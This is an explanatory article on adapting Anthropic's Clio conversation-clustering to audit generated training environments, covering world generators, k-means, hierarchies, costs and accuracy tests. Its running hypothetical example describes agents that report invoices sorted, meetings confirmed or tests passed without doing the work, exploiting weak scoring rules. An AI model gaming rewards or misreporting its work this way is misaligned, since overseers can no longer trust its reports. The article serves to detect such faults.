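# Using Clio-style conversation clustering to audit generated training environments

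## Why generated training worlds need an overview, and what clustering offers

An AI agent is a model that works in steps, receiving an observation and taking an action at each one. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks repeatedly and gets a number, the reward, for how well it did. Training makes the behaviour that earned reward more likely. The environment is whatever the agent acts in, such as a video game, a simulated road or a computer with files and a browser. An episode is one complete run of an agent in an environment. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on testing such agents, gives the usual definition, in which an episode ends when the agent completes the task, fails or reaches a time limit.

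Engineers have mostly built these environments by hand. A newer approach uses a world generator, a model or program that produces environments as code, simulated text or video that responds to actions. A generator can produce far more worlds than its designers can review, so the agent may learn from material that no person has looked at. Clustering, which sorts a large collection into groups of similar items, can give an overview of this material. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built a clustering system called Clio for conversations between people and Claude. Much of its design might also work for generated worlds, though some parts address needs specific to conversations.

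### Worlds as code, as text and as video

Some generators write worlds as ordinary programs. *AUTOENV* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) expands a short theme into a description of goals, rules and rewards, then condenses that into a structured specification. Coding agents write the program, run it and use the error messages to repair it until it works or a budget runs out. A world costs $4.12 on average, and the published ones average about 470 lines of code. Anyone could in principle read the rules of such a world, but skimming the description may mislead. In eight of the 36 published worlds, the team deliberately reversed the meanings of words, so poison might restore health and water reduce it.

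In a text simulator, the agent issues a command and a language model, rather than a program, writes what a real computer would have returned. The instructions to one simulator in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) begin "You are the environment" and require the model to reproduce the real system's errors and failures and not to help the agent.

The largest current example comes from the Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), published in June. The team trained a model on more than ten million recorded interactions to compute

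ô(t+1) = f(c, o(1)…o(t), a(1)…a(t)),

where the o's are the observations so far, the a's are the agent's actions, c is a text that sets up the world, and ô(t+1) is the predicted next observation. The model covers seven domains, among them web search, the command line, software engineering and Android phones, with screens represented as text. The set-up text can be very specific. In one example it describes a machine with 2 GB of free disk space, on which a software package must download completely and then fail to unpack.

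To train an agent this way, the Qwen Team took a small pool of recorded runs from OpenClaw, a platform on which agents carry out everyday computer work. They reduced each run to a seed, the starting material for generating worlds, which consisted of the computer's initial state and the user's request. From these seeds they made 4,000 environments by changing the files and accounts, rewording the requests, adjusting the difficulty and combining goals. They also generated a scoring rubric for each task to supply the reward. Training raised the agent's score from 65.4 to 69.7 on one test of computer work and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. When they used a general-purpose model as the simulator instead, the scores were 66.7 and 47.8, so the quality of the simulated worlds made a large difference. Even the better simulator was only partly faithful, scoring 58.71 out of 100 overall and 37.82 on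 web search on the team's own fidelity scale, though both figures were the highest of any model they tested.

Video world models generate what the agent sees. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turns a text prompt into a scene a user can move through at 24 frames per second for a few minutes (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025). It produces each frame from the description and the user's actions so far, without an explicit 3D model. It has no information about the agent's goal, so the task and reward must come from elsewhere.

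The SIMA Team's *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that plays in 3D worlds through a virtual keyboard and mouse. For part of its training, the agent practised in cities generated by another model, Genie 3, mostly on navigation tasks such as finding a lollipop in a candy store. A Gemini model scored the video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 as the threshold for success, and the team trained the agent on its own scored attempts. Scores rose on nearly all the city tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most tasks in natural landscapes that the team had kept out of training. The same kind of model scored the attempts before and after training, so the reliability of these gains depends on the accuracy of its scores. The team had calibrated it against human preferences on a small set of videos.

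Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) announcement called the result "a major milestone", while the SIMA Team's technical report called it a "first preliminary working example". The report's description fits the evidence better. The successor model, Genie 4, appeared as a research preview on 27 October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model*, and can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page lists worlds where agents like SIMA learn new skills among the future applications, and warns that objects can still shift or drift as a simulation continues.

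### What a designer loses

Someone who builds a game by hand knows what the player can do and what earns points. When the game's code is generated, people can learn this only by reading the code. Text and video simulators may have no complete set of rules to read. The simulator generates the result of opening a certain drawer only when the agent opens it, and that result appears only in the episode.

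Suppose a generator produces 100,000 office tasks. One asks the agent to sort a folder of invoices by month and then write a short report, but the generated scoring rule checks only that the report exists. An agent that writes "all invoices sorted" without opening a single file gets full reward. Suppose the same flaw occurs in a thousand of the tasks, including some that involve calendars or software tests. Each one runs without crashing and returns a reward, but training on them favours skipping the work.

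A designer who reads a few episodes will probably miss this. The fault affects one world in a hundred, so a random sample of fifty episodes, one from each of fifty worlds, has about a 60 per cent chance of containing no faulty world at all. The chance of it containing two or more, which is roughly what it would take to suspect a pattern and not an accident, is about 9 per cent. (This also assumes that the agent took the shortcut each time it was open; if it did so only now and then, the odds are worse.)

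Faults may come in families like this because, when the Qwen Team multiplied their seeds, they changed the concrete details but kept the underlying workflow. A flaw in one seed's workflow could therefore reappear in every world made from it. This is an inference from the method, not something the team reported. If it holds, a repeated fault would do more harm in training but should be easier to find in an audit, because it leaves many similar episodes behind.

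### Checking one world and auditing a distribution

Most existing checks test one world at a time. Zhang and colleagues began with 100 themes and automatically tested whether each resulting world ran, could produce valid levels and had rewards that reflected skill. Sixty-five worlds passed, and the team chose 36 of them to cover varied kinds of reward, observation and meaning, leaving out worlds that were too easy or too hard. This last step required judging the collection as a whole, which a team can do by looking through 65 worlds but hardly through 65,000.

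A distribution audit examines what kinds of worlds or episodes a training set contains, and in what proportions. The mix can be poor even when every world passes its own tests. For example, nine tenths of the set might be variations on renaming files. The audit does not replace those tests, because a set can look well balanced while individual worlds are broken.

*Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) offers direct evidence that the mix of training environments affects the agent. It distinguishes the "sample-level quality" of single environments from their distribution, and studies the distribution using a pool of 200 environments with visual observations. As the number of environment types grew under a fixed total computing budget, performance fluctuated and at some sizes fell, though this may partly reflect less practice on each type. A single model trained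 on a mixture averaged 43.2, against 48.4 for models trained separately on each environment. Replacing the images with text descriptions nearly eliminated this gap (69.5 against 70.4), so the effect is probably weaker in text-only environments. Still, a selection of 30 environments could outperform the full pool.

To make that selection, Zhu and colleagues first had to find out what their environments contained. They based their overview on records of behaviour because, they argue, task descriptions and code are a poor guide to what an agent has to learn in an environment. They collected 40 runs in each one, which already meant 8,000 runs for 200 environments. A language model then split every run into the abilities it called for, such as identifying a target's position, which gave them 72 core abilities across the pool.

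### How clustering works

Clustering doesn't need a list of categories in advance. The units it sorts, called records, can be whole episodes, single steps or the specifications of worlds. Suppose a language model has written a one-line summary of each of six episodes from the office tasks. A second model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the made-up ones below have two, so each summary is a point on a map.

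| | Summary of the episode | Embedding | Group after round 1 | Final group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Opens every invoice, sorts them, writes the report | (1, 4) | 1 | 1 |
| B | Reads the calendar, moves a clashing meeting, confirms | (2, 5) | 1 | 1 |
| C | Runs the tests, repairs the code, records a pass | (3, 3) | 2 | 1 |
| D | Writes the report without opening an invoice | (7, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| E | Confirms the meeting without opening the calendar | (8, 1) | 2 | 2 |
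| F | Records a pass without running the tests | (9, 3) | 2 | 2 |

The algorithm k-means divides such points into k groups, where the user picks k. Take k = 2 and let the points B and C serve as the first two centres. In round 1 each point joins the nearer centre. A goes with B, while D, E and F are all closer to C. The algorithm then moves each centre to the average position of its group, which gives (1.5, 4.5) and (6.75, 2.25). Measured from there, C is much closer to the first centre than to the second, so it changes groups. The averages become (2, 4) and (8, 2), no point wants to move any more, and the procedure stops. In general each round reduces, or leaves unchanged, the sum of squared distances

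Σⱼ Σ₍ₓ in group j₎ ‖x − μⱼ‖²,

where x is an embedding and μⱼ is the centre of group j. The result can depend on where the centres start.

Each group is so far only a list of points, so a language model reads its members and writes a cluster label, which is a name with a short description. For the second group it might write "Agent reports completion without doing the work". A designer can see from the two labels and their sizes that half of these episodes skip the task, even without having thought to search for that. With 100,000 episodes in a thousand clusters, the designer has a thousand labels to read, and related clusters can be grouped under broader headings.

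The toy example favors the method because its summaries mention whether the agent did the work. If they had recorded only the subject (invoices, meetings, tests), D would have been placed next to A, and the shortcut would have been scattered across every group. The choice of k, the number of groups, also matters. Too few groups hide a small pattern inside a large one, and too many split it up. Xu and colleagues faced this problem when they clustered the execution traces of failing agents to count how many different ways of failing each testing method had found. They repeated the count for values of k from 2 to 40, and their own method led at almost every value, which is more convincing than a lead at one chosen k. K-means also puts every record into some group, even a record that resembles no other.

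### Conversations and episodes

Anthropic built Clio because it had a similar problem with conversations. The *Clio* (2024) announcement contrasts the system with tests that depend on "knowing what to look for in advance". Clio summarises conversations, groups them by similarity and has Claude name the groups and arrange them in a hierarchy. In a run on one million conversations, web and mobile app development made up over 10 per cent and education over 7 per cent. The thousands of smaller clusters included topics that few people would have put on a checklist, such as dream interpretation and disaster preparedness. A distribution audit needs to find both the proportions of common categories and the categories nobody expected.

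In September 2024, Anthropic also used Clio to identify a network of automated accounts that used similarly structured prompts to produce spam for search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, and the abuse became visible only when similar conversations were viewed together. The fault in the thousand office worlds is easier to recognise, since a careful reader could see it in a single episode, but the reader would first have to find one of those episodes.

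Unlike generated episodes, conversations usually involve real people's private information. Anthropic therefore instructs Claude to leave private details out of the summaries and keeps topics with too few users or conversations out of the results. A generated episode usually involves no real person, and a rare kind of episode may be what the auditor wants to see. But the seeds used to generate episodes can contain real data. The Qwen Team's seeds included account configurations and workspace contents distilled from recorded runs, and a seed taken from a customer's log could carry that customer's data into every world made from it.

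The developer can also generate more episodes, whereas Anthropic cannot have a user repeat a past conversation with one detail changed. A developer who finds a dozen suspicious episodes can generate a thousand more from the same seeds, change the scoring rule in half of them, and measure how often the agent still skips the work.

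## How Clio turns conversations into a hierarchy of clusters

Anthropic's December 2024 paper describes Clio as a series of stages, most of which reduce the amount of text the next stage has to handle. Anthropic's announcement called these stages "powered entirely by Claude", which is slightly misleading, since a separate embedding model and an ordinary clustering algorithm form the basic groups. Claude writes the summaries they group and the cluster names that people read. The Claude models and prices in the paper date from 2024.

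### Choosing the conversations

Clio usually starts from an unfiltered random sample of Claude.ai conversations, which Anthropic drew in two ways. One was to pick whole conversations at random, so a conversation's length didn't affect its chance of selection. The other was to pick individual answers by Claude. If several came from the same conversation, Anthropic kept only the transcript up to and including the most recent one.

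Picking answers favours long conversations. If the sampler picks each answer independently with probability p, a conversation with n answers enters the sample with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 1 per cent, a conversation with one answer has a 1 per cent chance of being selected, and one with twenty answers has about an 18 per cent chance. The method also tends to lose the end of long conversations. When the sampler picks only one of twenty answers, the transcript ends at that answer, which is on average about halfway through the conversation.

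The choice affects how to read the results. Anthropic sampled whole conversations for its run on one million conversations, so the 10 per cent for web and mobile development is a share of conversations, and the share of messages could be quite different. Its comparison between languages, with a sample of about 2.28 million, sampled answers instead, which gave long conversations more weight.

Someone auditing generated episodes would have the same choice, between picking steps and picking whole episodes. Picking steps would often cut off the end of an episode, which is where the agent in the office example claims to have sorted the invoices and gets its reward. Picking whole episodes avoids this, but it can understate how much of the training data comes from long episodes. If a tenth of the episodes have 200 steps and the rest have 20, the long ones contain more than half of the steps the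 agent trains on. An auditor could pick whole episodes, record their lengths, and report each cluster's share of both episodes and steps.

Before Claude reads the sample, a program converts the transcripts to a standard format with labelled tags. It applies "special handling" to function calls (the commands through which a model operates other software), hidden instructions, images and metadata. The paper doesn't describe this handling. The omission hardly matters for ordinary chat, but function calls and their results make up most of an agent's episode, so anyone adapting Clio would have to decide how to present them to Claude.

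Analysts can then narrow the sample with a screener, a yes/no question that Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, answers for each conversation. Before the 2024 US elections, for example, Anthropic asked whether a conversation related to American politics or voting "even if only loosely". A question this broad lets in some irrelevant conversations, but these will mostly form their own clusters, which analysts can ignore. Conversations that the screener wrongly rejects are left out of every later stage.

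In an audit, a screener could select the episodes in which the agent tried to get around a restriction. An ordinary filter is better for facts already in the training log, such as whether the agent got full reward, because it uses less compute and doesn't depend on a model's interpretation of the episode.

### Asking a question about each conversation

Clio describes conversations by their facets, which are attributes such as the topic, the language or the number of turns. A program can count the turns, but for most other facets, Claude 3 Haiku reads the transcript and answers a question about it, such as "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?"

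The prompt limits the answer to two sentences and requires English, whatever the language of the conversation. The model must leave out names, other proper nouns and personal details, which is one of Clio's privacy protections. It must also assume neither good nor bad faith and be specific about harmful content. For some facets, including the user's request, the prompt also supplies the first words of the answer, so all the summaries for each of those facets begin the same way. This probably helps the later comparison, because differences in phrasing would otherwise make similar requests look less alike.

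Some facets have a fixed form. The language facet gives only the names of languages, which Anthropic checked with standard software. Another rates how concerning a conversation is, from 1 to 5.

The paper illustrates the process with conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models. One user wrote, "how can solve gpu consume when use trainer.train for finetuning llm". According to Clio's summary, the user wants code or guidance on reducing GPU consumption when fine-tuning a large language model. (GPUs are the processors that run such models, and fine-tuning is additional training on a smaller set of data.) The summary is easier to read than the message, but it leaves out the command the user was running.

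Other summaries in the same set contain small errors. In one, the topic of the caption a user requested changes from video marketing to digital marketing. Several include proper nouns, such as the game names Minecraft and Jailbreak, although the prompt forbids them.

These slips hardly affect an overview of topics, but in an episode, a single lost detail could be the one that matters. Episodes are also much longer. The paper's cost estimate assumes a 1,000-token conversation (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write) and a 100-token summary. A 100-token summary of a 50,000-token agent episode would have to leave out nearly everything.

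### How the question decides what counts as similar

Clio embeds only the summary, so the question the summary answers determines which conversations end up close together. Anthropic gives two example questions, one about the overall topic and one about the user's prompting style.

Another WildChat message asks, "How I can make a father in Mineraft custom npc mod?" The GPU message is about machine learning, while this one is about changing a video game, so the two should end up far apart if the model is asked to describe the topic. If it is asked about prompting style instead, it would probably describe both as short how-to questions with mistakes in the English, and Clio would place them close together. A long, carefully written question about GPU memory would then be far from both.

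The analyst doesn't need a list of categories in advance but does have to choose what kind of similarity to look for. For the office tasks, asking about the subject would scatter the shortcuts across clusters, as in the six-episode example, while asking how the agent obtained its reward would group them together. Neither question would reveal a simulator in which saved files vanish between steps, because that is a fault in the simulator's responses. To find it, an auditor would need a third question, perhaps whether any observation contradicts an earlier one.

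Asking separate questions about each episode's subject, behaviour and faults takes more compute than using one long prompt, but it gives separate groupings, each with a clear meaning. A two-sentence answer to a single prompt can't hold much, and its embedding would mix all three into one measure of similarity. The subject may well dominate that measure, since it differs most from one episode to the next. This argument is based on how the method works, and the paper doesn't test it.

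### Forming the base clusters

Clio embeds each summary as a vector of 768 numbers using all-mpnet-base-v2, a publicly available model. It then runs k-means on the embeddings of one facet, such as the request, to form the base clusters, which are the lowest level of the hierarchy. The other facets remain attached to the conversations for later use.

Anthropic tried other clustering methods but mostly uses k-means because it is fast and worked "surprisingly well". The paper attributes the good results to the way types of conversation blend into one another. A request for a healthy recipe is close to a request for nutritional advice, which is close to a request for a diet and exercise plan, with no natural gaps between them. K-means can work without such gaps because it divides the whole space into neighbourhoods around its centres.

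Earlier systems also used language models to organise text, but with different methods. *Concept Induction* (Lam, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) condenses texts to bullet points, embeds them and groups them with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions and can leave unusual items unassigned. A language model then names the ideas that the grouped items share. Nomic's Atlas tool builds a hierarchy of clusters from embeddings and labels them with a language model. *TnT-LLM* (Wan, Safavi and colleagues, 2024) uses a model to draft and revise categories directly from batches of conversation summaries.

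The case for k-means may be weaker for generated environments. When a developer makes thousands of environments from a small pool of seeds, the results might form tight, well-separated clumps, one for each seed. HDBSCAN could find such clumps without a value for k, and the episodes it left unassigned would be a natural place to look for one-off faults. An auditor can't know in advance whether generated episodes form such clumps, but could run both algorithms on the same embeddings with little extra computation.

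Anthropic adjusts the number of clusters, k, to the size of the dataset, and k can reach many thousands. The company keeps the exact values secret because they would help people work out how much coordinated activity could go on without showing up as a distinct cluster.

In a made-up example, Clio divides a million conversations into 5,000 clusters, an average of 200 conversations each. Twenty similar requests from a spam network would probably go unnoticed in a larger cluster about marketing, while two thousand would probably fill several clusters of their own. A spammer who knew the number of clusters could send few enough requests to stay hidden.

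A developer auditing generated worlds doesn't usually face an opponent who adapts to the audit, so the developer can publish k and repeat the analysis with several values. The average cluster size shows roughly what each value could reveal. With 100,000 episodes and k at 1,000, the average cluster contains 100 episodes, so a fault that appears in 1,000 episodes could fill about ten clusters, provided that the summaries mention it. A fault that appears in 20 episodes would more likely remain hidden inside a larger cluster. Raising k to 5,000 would reduce the average to 20 episodes per cluster, but would also produce 5,000 labels to organise.

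### Naming a cluster

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model than Haiku, names each base cluster. It reads 50 summaries picked at random from the cluster and the 50 summaries closest to the cluster's centre that k-means assigned to other clusters. It then writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words. For the request facet, the name has to be an instruction, such as "Brainstorm ideas for a birthday party". The GPU question went into a base cluster called "Provide technical guidance on large language model development and implementation".

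The examples from outside the cluster help make the names specific. Suppose one cluster contains requests to repair Python code and its neighbour contains requests to repair JavaScript. A model that saw only the first cluster might call it "Help debug code", which would fit both. Seeing the JavaScript requests too should prompt it to mention Python. The prompt also gives examples of precise names, including "Generate blog spam for gambling websites", and warns against general ones like "Help with homework".

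A cluster's name can still leave out a minority of its episodes. If 20 of the 1,000 episodes in a cluster involve a shortcut, there is more than a one-in-three chance that none of the 20 appears among the 50 summaries Claude reads. Even if one or two do appear, Claude is instructed to choose a name that reflects most of the summaries. The name is therefore a good guide to what is typical of a cluster, but not to its exceptions. An auditor could have the model write a second description listing whatever seems out of place, though finding rare faults would still require a larger sample.

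### Building the hierarchy

Clio groups the base clusters under broader ones and repeats the process until it has a manageable number at the top. Anthropic's method keeps the ratio between the sizes of successive levels constant:

nₗ / nₗ₋₁ = (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L − 1)),

where nₗ is the number of clusters at level l, n_base and n_top are the numbers at the bottom and the top, and L is the number of levels. With 1,000 base clusters, 10 top clusters and three levels, the ratio is (10/1,000)^(1/2) = 0.1, so the middle level has 100 clusters. With four levels the ratio would be about 0.215, and the levels would have 1,000, 215, 46 and 10.

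These numbers are only targets. The prompts accept anything from half to one and a half times the target, so a middle level of 50 or 150 would be acceptable. (The text of the paper gives the range as nₗ ± 1.5 nₗ, which would allow a negative number of clusters and is presumably a misprint.)

To build each level, Clio first embeds the names and descriptions of the clusters below it. In the three-level example, k-means then divides the 1,000 base-cluster embeddings into 25 neighbourhoods averaging 40 clusters each. Clio needs this step because the full list of names and descriptions might be too long for Claude to read at once.

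Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads the clusters in each neighbourhood and proposes broader headings for them. Its prompt also includes the nearest clusters outside the neighbourhood, so that a theme on the border between two neighbourhoods is weighted correctly. Because Claude works on each neighbourhood separately, the 25 lists of headings will overlap. For example, one might include "Help with school mathematics" and another "Assist students with maths homework". Claude then merges the lists into about 100 distinct headings, with instructions to prefer specific names to vague ones.

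Claude then assigns each of the 1,000 base clusters to the heading that fits best. It gets the headings in random order, because a model's choice may depend on where an item appears in a list. It has to choose one even if none fits well. Once all the clusters are assigned, Claude writes a new name and description for each heading, based on the clusters under it. The 100 middle clusters then go through the same steps to produce the 10 at the top.

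Anthropic also tried HDBSCAN and agglomerative clustering for this job. Agglomerative clustering builds a tree by repeatedly merging the closest groups. Anthropic found that both methods gave worse results, but the paper reports no measurements of the difference.

The GPU question's middle-level cluster, "Implement and explain machine learning algorithms and models", was still informative. Its top-level cluster, "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields", also contained a conversation in which a user asked for things that are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real". A heading that covers both philosophy and GPU consumption is almost useless to the analyst. The Minecraft question is odd in a different way, because its base and top clusters have exactly the same name.

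Claude builds these levels from the names and descriptions of clusters, without rereading the conversations. If a base cluster's label doesn't mention a shortcut, the shortcut can't appear in any heading above it. The forced assignment can also hide a strange base cluster under a bland heading where nobody thinks to look. An auditor should therefore use the upper levels to navigate and do the checking in the base clusters.

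Anthropic's prompts for Clio describe the purpose as safety and monitoring, and they tell Claude that headings which clearly describe harmful behaviour are "slightly preferred". A developer auditing generated environments could change this to a preference for headings that describe faults, such as missing files or rewards for unfinished work. This would make faults easier to find, but it might also lead the model to choose an alarming heading when only a few members of the cluster fit it.

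### The map, the tree and the overlays

Analysts can view the results as a tree or as a map. In the tree, they open a broad category to see the narrower clusters inside it. The map shows clusters as areas, with similar ones close together, and reveals smaller clusters as analysts zoom in.

To make the map, Clio uses UMAP to reduce the 768 numbers for each conversation to two. UMAP is designed to keep each point near its closest neighbours, in this case 15 of them. Two dimensions can't preserve all the distances between points in 768, so the gaps on the map are only a rough guide to how different two clusters are. Clio does this projection after the clustering, and it doesn't affect any of the results in the paper.

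Analysts can explore the clusters using facets that played no part in the clustering. When an analyst selects a cluster, a sidebar shows how its conversations divide by language or length, and how this has changed over time. The analyst can also colour the whole map by a facet, such as the share of conversations in Spanish or the share in which Claude refused.

Anthropic compared languages by dividing each language's share of a cluster by its share of the whole sample. For Chinese, this ratio was 4.4 in a cluster of requests to write crime, thriller and mystery fiction. If Chinese made up 5 per cent of the whole sample, for example, it would have made up 22 per cent of that cluster. Several clusters may cover nearly the same subject, and another cluster about crime fiction could have a different ratio.

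Overlays may be the most useful part of the interface for an audit because they can use exact data. Suppose the auditor clusters the office episodes by task and finds a group called "Sort invoices and write a report". The training log contains the reward for each episode, and a program can count how many invoices the agent opened. If the cluster has a high average reward but the agent opened no invoices in most of its episodes, the auditor can spot the shortcut even though neither the cluster's name nor any summary mentioned it.

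The auditor could also colour the map by seed. If nearly all the suspicious episodes come from a single seed, the developer knows which one to repair or remove. If they come from many seeds, the fault is more likely in the generator or in how it writes scoring rules.

An overlay can miss a shortcut that is spread evenly across clusters. If the shortcut affects 1 per cent of the episodes in every cluster, the whole map will have the same faint colour. The auditor then has to select the affected episodes and cluster them on their own, or ask a question that separates them from the rest.

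Clio also has a "traces" feature that opens representative examples from a cluster. Anthropic restricts it to authorised staff for private conversations, but the paper lists synthetic data among the cases where it is generally available. An auditor of generated episodes could therefore go straight from a cluster's label to example episodes, unless the seeds contained private data.

### What a run costs

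Anthropic estimated the cost of a run on 100,000 conversations, with 1,000 base clusters and three levels, at the prices of 2024.

| Step | Model | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facet extraction | Claude 3 Haiku | 130 million | 10 million | $45.00 |
| Cluster labelling | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 million | 50,000 | $3.75 |
| Hierarchy | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18,000 | 600 | $0.06 |
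| Total | | | | $48.81 |

The first line follows from the assumptions. Each conversation has 1,000 tokens and the prompt adds 300, for a total of 130 million input tokens at $0.25 per million. Each summary has 100 tokens, for a total of 10 million output tokens at $1.25 per million.

The figure for labelling looks too low. Claude reads 100 summaries of 100 tokens for each of the 1,000 clusters, or 10 million tokens in total, which is ten times the number in the table. At $3 per million, the difference would add $27 and bring the total cost to about $76. The hierarchy figure also seems too low. Claude has to assign 1,000 base clusters one at a time, with the list of possible headings in every prompt, and 18,000 tokens would allow only 18 per assignment. The paper describes its numbers as rough. Even with these corrections, a run would probably have cost less than a tenth of a cent per conversation.

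Agents' episodes would cost more to process because they are longer. At 50,000 tokens each, extracting one facet from 100,000 episodes would have cost about $1,270 at the same prices. The later steps would cost no more, because they work from summaries of the same length. Each additional open-ended question would need another pass through the episodes, so the number of questions affects the total cost much more than the number of clusters does.

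Trying a different k takes comparatively little compute, because the summaries and embeddings can be reused and only the clustering, labelling and hierarchy have to run again. Kura, an open-source reproduction of Clio, saves its intermediate results so that later runs can reuse them. In its developers' published example, a run took 21.9 seconds the first time and 2.1 seconds when it could reuse saved work.

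## How accurate Clio's clusters are, and how that was tested

Anthropic tested Clio by having reviewers check samples of its output by hand and by running it on artificial conversations whose topics the company already knew. The second method suits an audit of generated worlds because a world generator can produce test material with known topics on request.

### Checking each stage by hand

Anthropic's reviewers compared 200 conversations with their summaries. Half were random conversations from Claude.ai, and the company's automated safety tools had flagged the other half as potentially harmful. The reviewers found that 96 per cent of the summaries were accurate. They also checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to base clusters and 1,094 assignments of clusters to broader headings.

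| Part of the output | Sample | Accurate, random data | Accurate, flagged data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 200 conversations | 93% | 98% |
| Titles of base clusters | 183 clusters | 99% | 96% |
| Titles of higher-level clusters | 183 clusters | 95% | 99% |

Across both kinds of data, 97 per cent of the higher-level titles were accurate. In the average base cluster, about 3 per cent of the conversations didn't clearly belong. Many of these were still close to the cluster's topic, such as a request to analyse a stock in a cluster about business case studies. Inaccurate titles for flagged conversations were usually too vague about the type of harm.

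The summaries failed mainly on long conversations with several topics, where they left out some of the user's requests but tended to keep the more harmful ones. This is a bigger problem for agent episodes, which are longer. A summary might mention that the agent deleted a customer's files but leave out that it never opened the invoices, because skipping them doesn't look harmful.

The summaries were checked on small samples. For random conversations, 93 of 100 summaries were accurate, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 86 to 97 per cent. The paper also doesn't report how many reviewers there were or how often they agreed.

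Checking the stages separately can also miss errors that carry over from one stage to the next. If a summary leaves out a request, a reviewer who sees only the summary may find nothing wrong with the cluster. The paper's examples of right and wrong assignments quote summaries, so the reviewers probably worked from the summaries.

### Rebuilding a known set of topics

To test the stages together, Anthropic generated conversations from known categories. Researchers wrote 20 broad categories, such as "financial planning and investment". They used a version of Claude trained to be helpful, without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, to divide each category into narrower ones. Claude then wrote several opening messages for each narrower category, varying the length, tone and language at random, and continued each conversation as if a real user had started it. This produced 19,476 conversations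 in 15 languages, or about 970 per broad category.

Clio summarised these conversations and formed base clusters without knowing the categories. Anthropic then fixed the next level of the hierarchy to the 20 known categories, and Claude assigned each base cluster to the one that fitted best. The score is the share of conversations that ended up in the category they came from:

accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[g(b(i)) = c(i)],

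where N is the number of conversations, b(i) is the base cluster of conversation i, g(b(i)) is the category Claude chose for that cluster, and c(i) is the true category. The bracket counts as 1 if the two categories match and 0 if they don't.

Clio scored 94 per cent, against 5 per cent for random guessing. Scores by language ranged from 92.7 per cent for Georgian to 95.4 per cent for English. Errors can occur when a base cluster mixes conversations from two categories or when Claude assigns a whole cluster to the wrong category. The overall score doesn't separate these two kinds of error.

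Comparing clusters with Claude's direct classification of every conversation is a more demanding test than comparing them with random guessing. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), a study of Claude conversations, did this using a standard list of occupational tasks. Assigning whole clusters to tasks gave similar results to classifying individual conversations for many questions, including how AI use differs between groups of occupations. This supports using clusters to estimate broad proportions, but both methods relied on Claude, so they could share the same mistakes.

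Anthropic repeated the reconstruction test on 19,488 conversations from 18 harmful or unethical categories, and accuracy fell to 84 per cent. The company suggests that accuracy fell because Claude was evasive when processing this material, the same evasiveness had lowered the quality of the test conversations, and some categories overlapped. For example, a conversation about a false cure could fit both conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health practices.

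Anthropic didn't test these explanations separately. The manual review is some evidence against the first, since 98 per cent of the summaries of flagged conversations were accurate. Poor test data and overlapping categories seem more likely causes. Overlapping categories would also be a problem in an audit, because "the scoring rule checks the wrong file" and "the agent gets full reward for unfinished work" could describe the same episode.

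These scores apply only to the test in which Clio was given the right categories. Anthropic also let Clio build the whole hierarchy itself, then compared the results with the true categories by eye. Most software questions went under a heading about software development, but many geopolitics questions went under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues", which Anthropic calls technically correct but suboptimal. Anthropic judged the groupings sensible overall but gave no score. The 94 per cent therefore does not measure how well Clio discovers categories nobody has supplied, which an auditor looking for unexpected faults would most want to know.

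### Small categories

The test categories were also large. If the average base cluster held 100 conversations, a typical category would have filled nearly ten clusters. The test doesn't show whether Clio would have given a category of 30 conversations its own cluster.

Even with 94 per cent accuracy, the results for a small category can be misleading. Suppose 100,000 records fall into 20 categories, one of which has only 1,000 records, and Clio places 94 per cent of each category correctly and spreads its mistakes evenly over the others. The small category would keep 940 of its own records and gain about 313 from other categories. It would appear about 25 per cent larger than it is, and about a quarter of the records assigned to it would belong elsewhere.

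An auditor needs to measure recall, the share of the records of a given type that the pipeline finds. Anthropic's manual review mostly checked whether the records already in a cluster belonged there. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), a study of the variety in language models' answers, also checked for omissions. Annotators judged whether claims left outside a cluster should have been in it. Using a language model they had checked against the annotators' judgements, the researchers then estimated the rate of missing claims at 13.79 per cent. The same clusters scored 4.17 out of 5 for how well their members fitted together, so a cluster can look coherent and still be incomplete.

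### Whether a second run would agree

Two runs of Clio on the same data can differ, because k-means depends on its starting centres and Anthropic ran the labelling model at a setting that allows some randomness. The Clio paper doesn't report any repeated runs.

Researchers often compare two groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which looks at every pair of records and asks whether the two groupings agree about keeping them together:

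ARI = (S − E) / (M − E).

S is the number of pairs that are together in both groupings, E is the number expected by chance, and M is the number of pairs together in a single grouping, averaged over the two groupings. Identical groupings score 1, and chance agreement scores about 0.

The six office episodes from the earlier example show how sensitive this measure is in a small collection. The groups were {A, B} and {C, D, E, F} after round 1, and {A, B, C} and {D, E, F} at the end. The first grouping puts 7 pairs of episodes together and the second puts 6 together, with 4 pairs in common. With 15 possible pairs, E in the formula is 7 × 6 / 15 = 2.8 and M is 6.5. The index is (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8), or about 0.32, although only episode C changed groups. In a large collection, moving a single record would make almost no difference.

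Studies of other data have found moderate to good agreement between repeated runs. *Modeling Discourse Profiles in Climate Misinformation Discourse* (2026) ran k-means ten times on social-media comments, with 21 clusters, and got an average index of 0.741. *AgentGrad* (2026), a method for improving agents' prompts, had a language model group feedback directly. Five runs on the same feedback agreed less well, with indices of 0.515 and 0.412 on two datasets. Neither result can be used to predict how stable a run with thousands of clusters would be.

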